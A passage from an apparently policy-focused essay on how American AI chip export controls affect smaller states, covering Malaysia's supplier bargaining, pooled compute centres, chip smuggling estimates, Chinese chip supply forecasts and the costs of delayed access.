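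Malaysia had a similar experience. In September its government was leaning towards Huawei's older Ascend 910C for a 2 billion ringgit (about $490 million) national AI cloud (The Business Times' *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips for AI project despite US warning*). In November Washington offered the project $50 million and possible help from American companies (The Business Times' *US, Malaysia to strengthen sovereign AI cloud development*). The two governments announced this the day before Malaysian companies began to need licences for American chips. Malaysia kept the right to choose its suppliers.

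Both governments could bargain because Washington wanted to keep Huawei out. The tactic works even if Huawei can deliver only a few thousand chips, but it is less useful to a country whose choice matters little to either side.

Substitutes are easier to find for models than for chips. Chinese developers also sell hosted models, though none matches the best American ones. A government can also rent an open-weight model cheaply from several companies, and if one developer stops releasing weights, others may continue. Among the older technologies, India could afford to build the PARAM supercomputer, but most poor states could not have done the same. Commercial satellite images were a much cheaper substitute for owning a satellite.

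### Who loses sales

American software makers fought the encryption controls because foreign customers were turning to competitors. Satellite companies and Cray had similar complaints. Degrading the GPS signal created no such pressure because the United States provided the signal for free.

Chip controls have cost Nvidia money in China. Its share of the Chinese market for AI chips has fallen to zero, while Huawei expects $12 billion in revenue from such chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion (Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026)). The Trump administration loosened the rules on two older Nvidia chips in 2025, but Chinese officials have also discouraged purchases, so Washington could not restore all the lost sales by itself.

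Smaller states can expect less help from American companies than in the 1990s, when the main American sellers all wanted the encryption controls to end. Nvidia cannot make enough chips for its existing customers, so chips refused to Thailand may go to a buyer in Texas. American cloud companies, which include some of the country's largest chip buyers, gain from November's licence rule because they are exempt and their competitors in smaller states are not.

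Developers of hosted models have more to lose. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that these developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, although the June 2026 order showed that the government can override their commercial interests. James Lewis, writing for CEPA, expects the order to send European and Asian customers to Chinese open-weight models, because no country can suddenly ban the use of those models. He considers the belief that American technology is unique to be one of the greatest flaws in export control policy.

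Companies disagree about open-weight models. In July 2026, after reports that Washington might restrict Chinese ones, an association of small technology companies protested to the government on behalf of 179 founders and member firms. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others published a statement supporting open weights. The leading developers of closed models did not sign the original version, and OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite case in Washington that week.

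### Sharing and pooling

Anyone can pass on an encryption program or an open-weight model, and any number of people can use the same navigation signal. Satellite images are easy to copy, but contracts often forbid copying them. Supercomputer users can share a machine unless the seller objects, which is why India's weather service had to turn away weapons engineers. Users of a hosted model can share its answers, including fixes for faulty software, but the developer decides who gets an account.

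States can pool AI chips by building one data centre together. If ten countries that can each afford 600 chips build a single cluster of 6,000, they can train a model ten times faster than any of them could alone. The shared centre also needs far fewer staff than ten separate ones would, which matters most to countries with few engineers.

The European Union has the most developed arrangement of this kind. Through EuroHPC, a joint programme, European countries share the cost of supercomputers. The EU also plans four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI processors each. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with Colossus 2, a single site of the American company SpaceXAI, which has some 550,000 newer processors, more than all the planned European sites combined. Even so, one gigafactory would have as many chips as a 2026 frontier cluster, and researchers in Estonia or Malta could not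 expect their own governments to provide a facility of that size.

Countries that pool their computing share the cost, but they still need permission to get the chips. The gigafactories will use imported chips, and European industry pays roughly twice the American price for electricity. Poorer regions would also face legal complications. Under the November rule, a shared centre in Nairobi could serve Ugandan companies freely, but it would have to count the chips it rented to companies from Somalia and South Sudan, which are under American arms embargoes. If that number passed about 758 H100s, the centre's suppliers would need a licence.

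A shared centre also lets Washington block all the participating countries by refusing one order. An order of 6,000 chips could require an agreement between governments, while ten separate orders of 600 may attract little attention. India's 2026 supercomputer, which the United Arab Emirates paid for, runs on American chips, so both countries' investment depends on American permission.

### Falling costs

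Critics of chip controls have a good argument in AI's growing efficiency. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips are no longer a permanent chokepoint, because developers keep finding ways to do more with less computing power. The compute needed to train an equivalent model halves every eight months, so a run that takes 10,000 chips today would take 1,250 in two years. A state limited to 1,250 chips could then train the same model in the same time, so the restriction would have delayed it by two years rather than excluded it.

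Clever engineering does not help a state keep pace with the leaders, who can apply the same methods to far more chips. Chatham House's main example is DeepSeek, which produced highly competitive models at much lower cost than American companies. But Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train a later model on Huawei chips, failed even with Huawei's engineers present, and returned to Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* finds that other top Chinese developers also rely mainly on Nvidia. DeepSeek's record is evidence that clever engineering can stretch a limited supply of good chips, but not that it can replace them.

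Chatham House also points to smuggling. Feith cites a median estimate that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute. Even the low end of the range, which runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, is large. But China has rich technology companies and a market big enough to support smuggling. A university in a small country is unlikely to find a smuggler to supply it, and might lose its legal suppliers if it tried. Chip controls that fail against China can therefore still restrict states that nobody meant to target.

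### More chips from China

Chinese supply could grow enough to change this. SMIC's factories could make far more AI processors than Huawei now makes. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculates that they could produce tens of millions a year if they made nothing else. Bernstein, a financial research firm, forecasts that China's capacity to make AI chips will exceed its domestic demand by 2028, according to Forkast. American Affairs (2026), a policy journal, expects Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment to dramatically affect the world market by the end of the decade.

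Memory is the main reason to doubt an early surplus of Chinese AI chips. AI processors are of little use without fast enough memory, and the foreign memory Chinese companies stockpiled before American controls tightened in December 2024 was expected to run out in 2026. Using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei could make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output that year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025) also projected that Huawei would fall further behind, from 5% of Nvidia's output in 2025 to 2% in 2027. Under Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, still at most 18% of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028.

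All these studies are about whether China can catch up with the United States, but a smaller state needs far less compute. If Huawei exported just 5% of its 2026 output, foreign buyers would get 44,000 H100-equivalents, almost as many as the 2025 plan would have allowed one country over three years. In the optimistic scenario for 2030, the same share would be at least 600,000. Chinese exports could therefore greatly increase the compute available to several smaller states even while China remained far behind the United States.

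It is uncertain whether Beijing would allow this. It is encouraging companies to sell Chinese AI technology abroad, but its own developers are short of chips, and exports would make them wait longer. The Ascend 960, due in 2027, may ease the shortage, since Huawei says each generation doubles the computing power of the last. A country that bought Chinese chips would also depend on China for spare parts, software updates and the next generation.

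### Tasks that need only so much

The strongest argument against worrying about the restrictions is that some tasks require only a fixed level of capability, because this argument doesn't depend on any forecast. Steering a drone or translating documents, for example, already takes very little compute. If a hospital needs a model that reads scans as well as a good radiologist, a much better model in California does not make the hospital's model worse.

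Many of the tasks a poor state wants AI for are probably of this kind. For these tasks, the comparison with encryption is fair if the state has a good model and enough chips to run it. Denying the state all chips would still block these uses, as it might for a hospital in an embargoed country.

The level of AI capability that is sufficient can also rise. A filter that catches today's fraudulent emails may fail once criminals write them with a better model. Last year's coding model may still work well for a Malaysian software company, but its rivals in Singapore may deliver faster with a newer one. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that companies without advanced models fall behind foreign competitors in productivity and lose protection against attacks.

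### The harm from controls that fail late

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that a restriction on AI "fails slowly", and that a state suffers real harm if it is locked out for months or years while capabilities are growing fast. They therefore disagree with people who conclude that controls are no cause for worry if they are bound to fail.

One advantage of waiting is that later chips provide more compute per dollar. Suppose Washington stopped a state from buying 10,000 H100s at $30,000 each in 2023, but let it spend the same $300 million in 2026. At $40,000 each, the state could buy 7,500 B300s, which provide about as much compute as 28,000 H100s, or nearly three times what it first wanted. If it only wanted to run a weather model or a translation service, the delay might leave it with no lasting disadvantage.

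But the state would have gone three years without those chips. Its engineers might have moved abroad to find work, and its companies might have lost customers who would not return. If the world's compute doubled every seven months, it would have grown about 35-fold in that time, so the late purchase would buy a much smaller share of the total than the original.

Some losses are permanent, and others last for years after controls end. An intelligence service that read a government's weakly encrypted messages in 1997 still knew their contents after the controls ended in 2000. South Korea kept its awkward banking software for many years after browsers offered strong encryption everywhere. Similarly, a ministry that loses its citizens' records to an attacker cannot restore their privacy by getting a better model six months later.

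A delay can also protect a smaller state if it keeps a dangerous capability from criminals or a hostile neighbour for the same period. The net effect on the state depends on whether its attackers have to wait as long as it does, and attackers who steal access to a hosted model do not have to wait that long.
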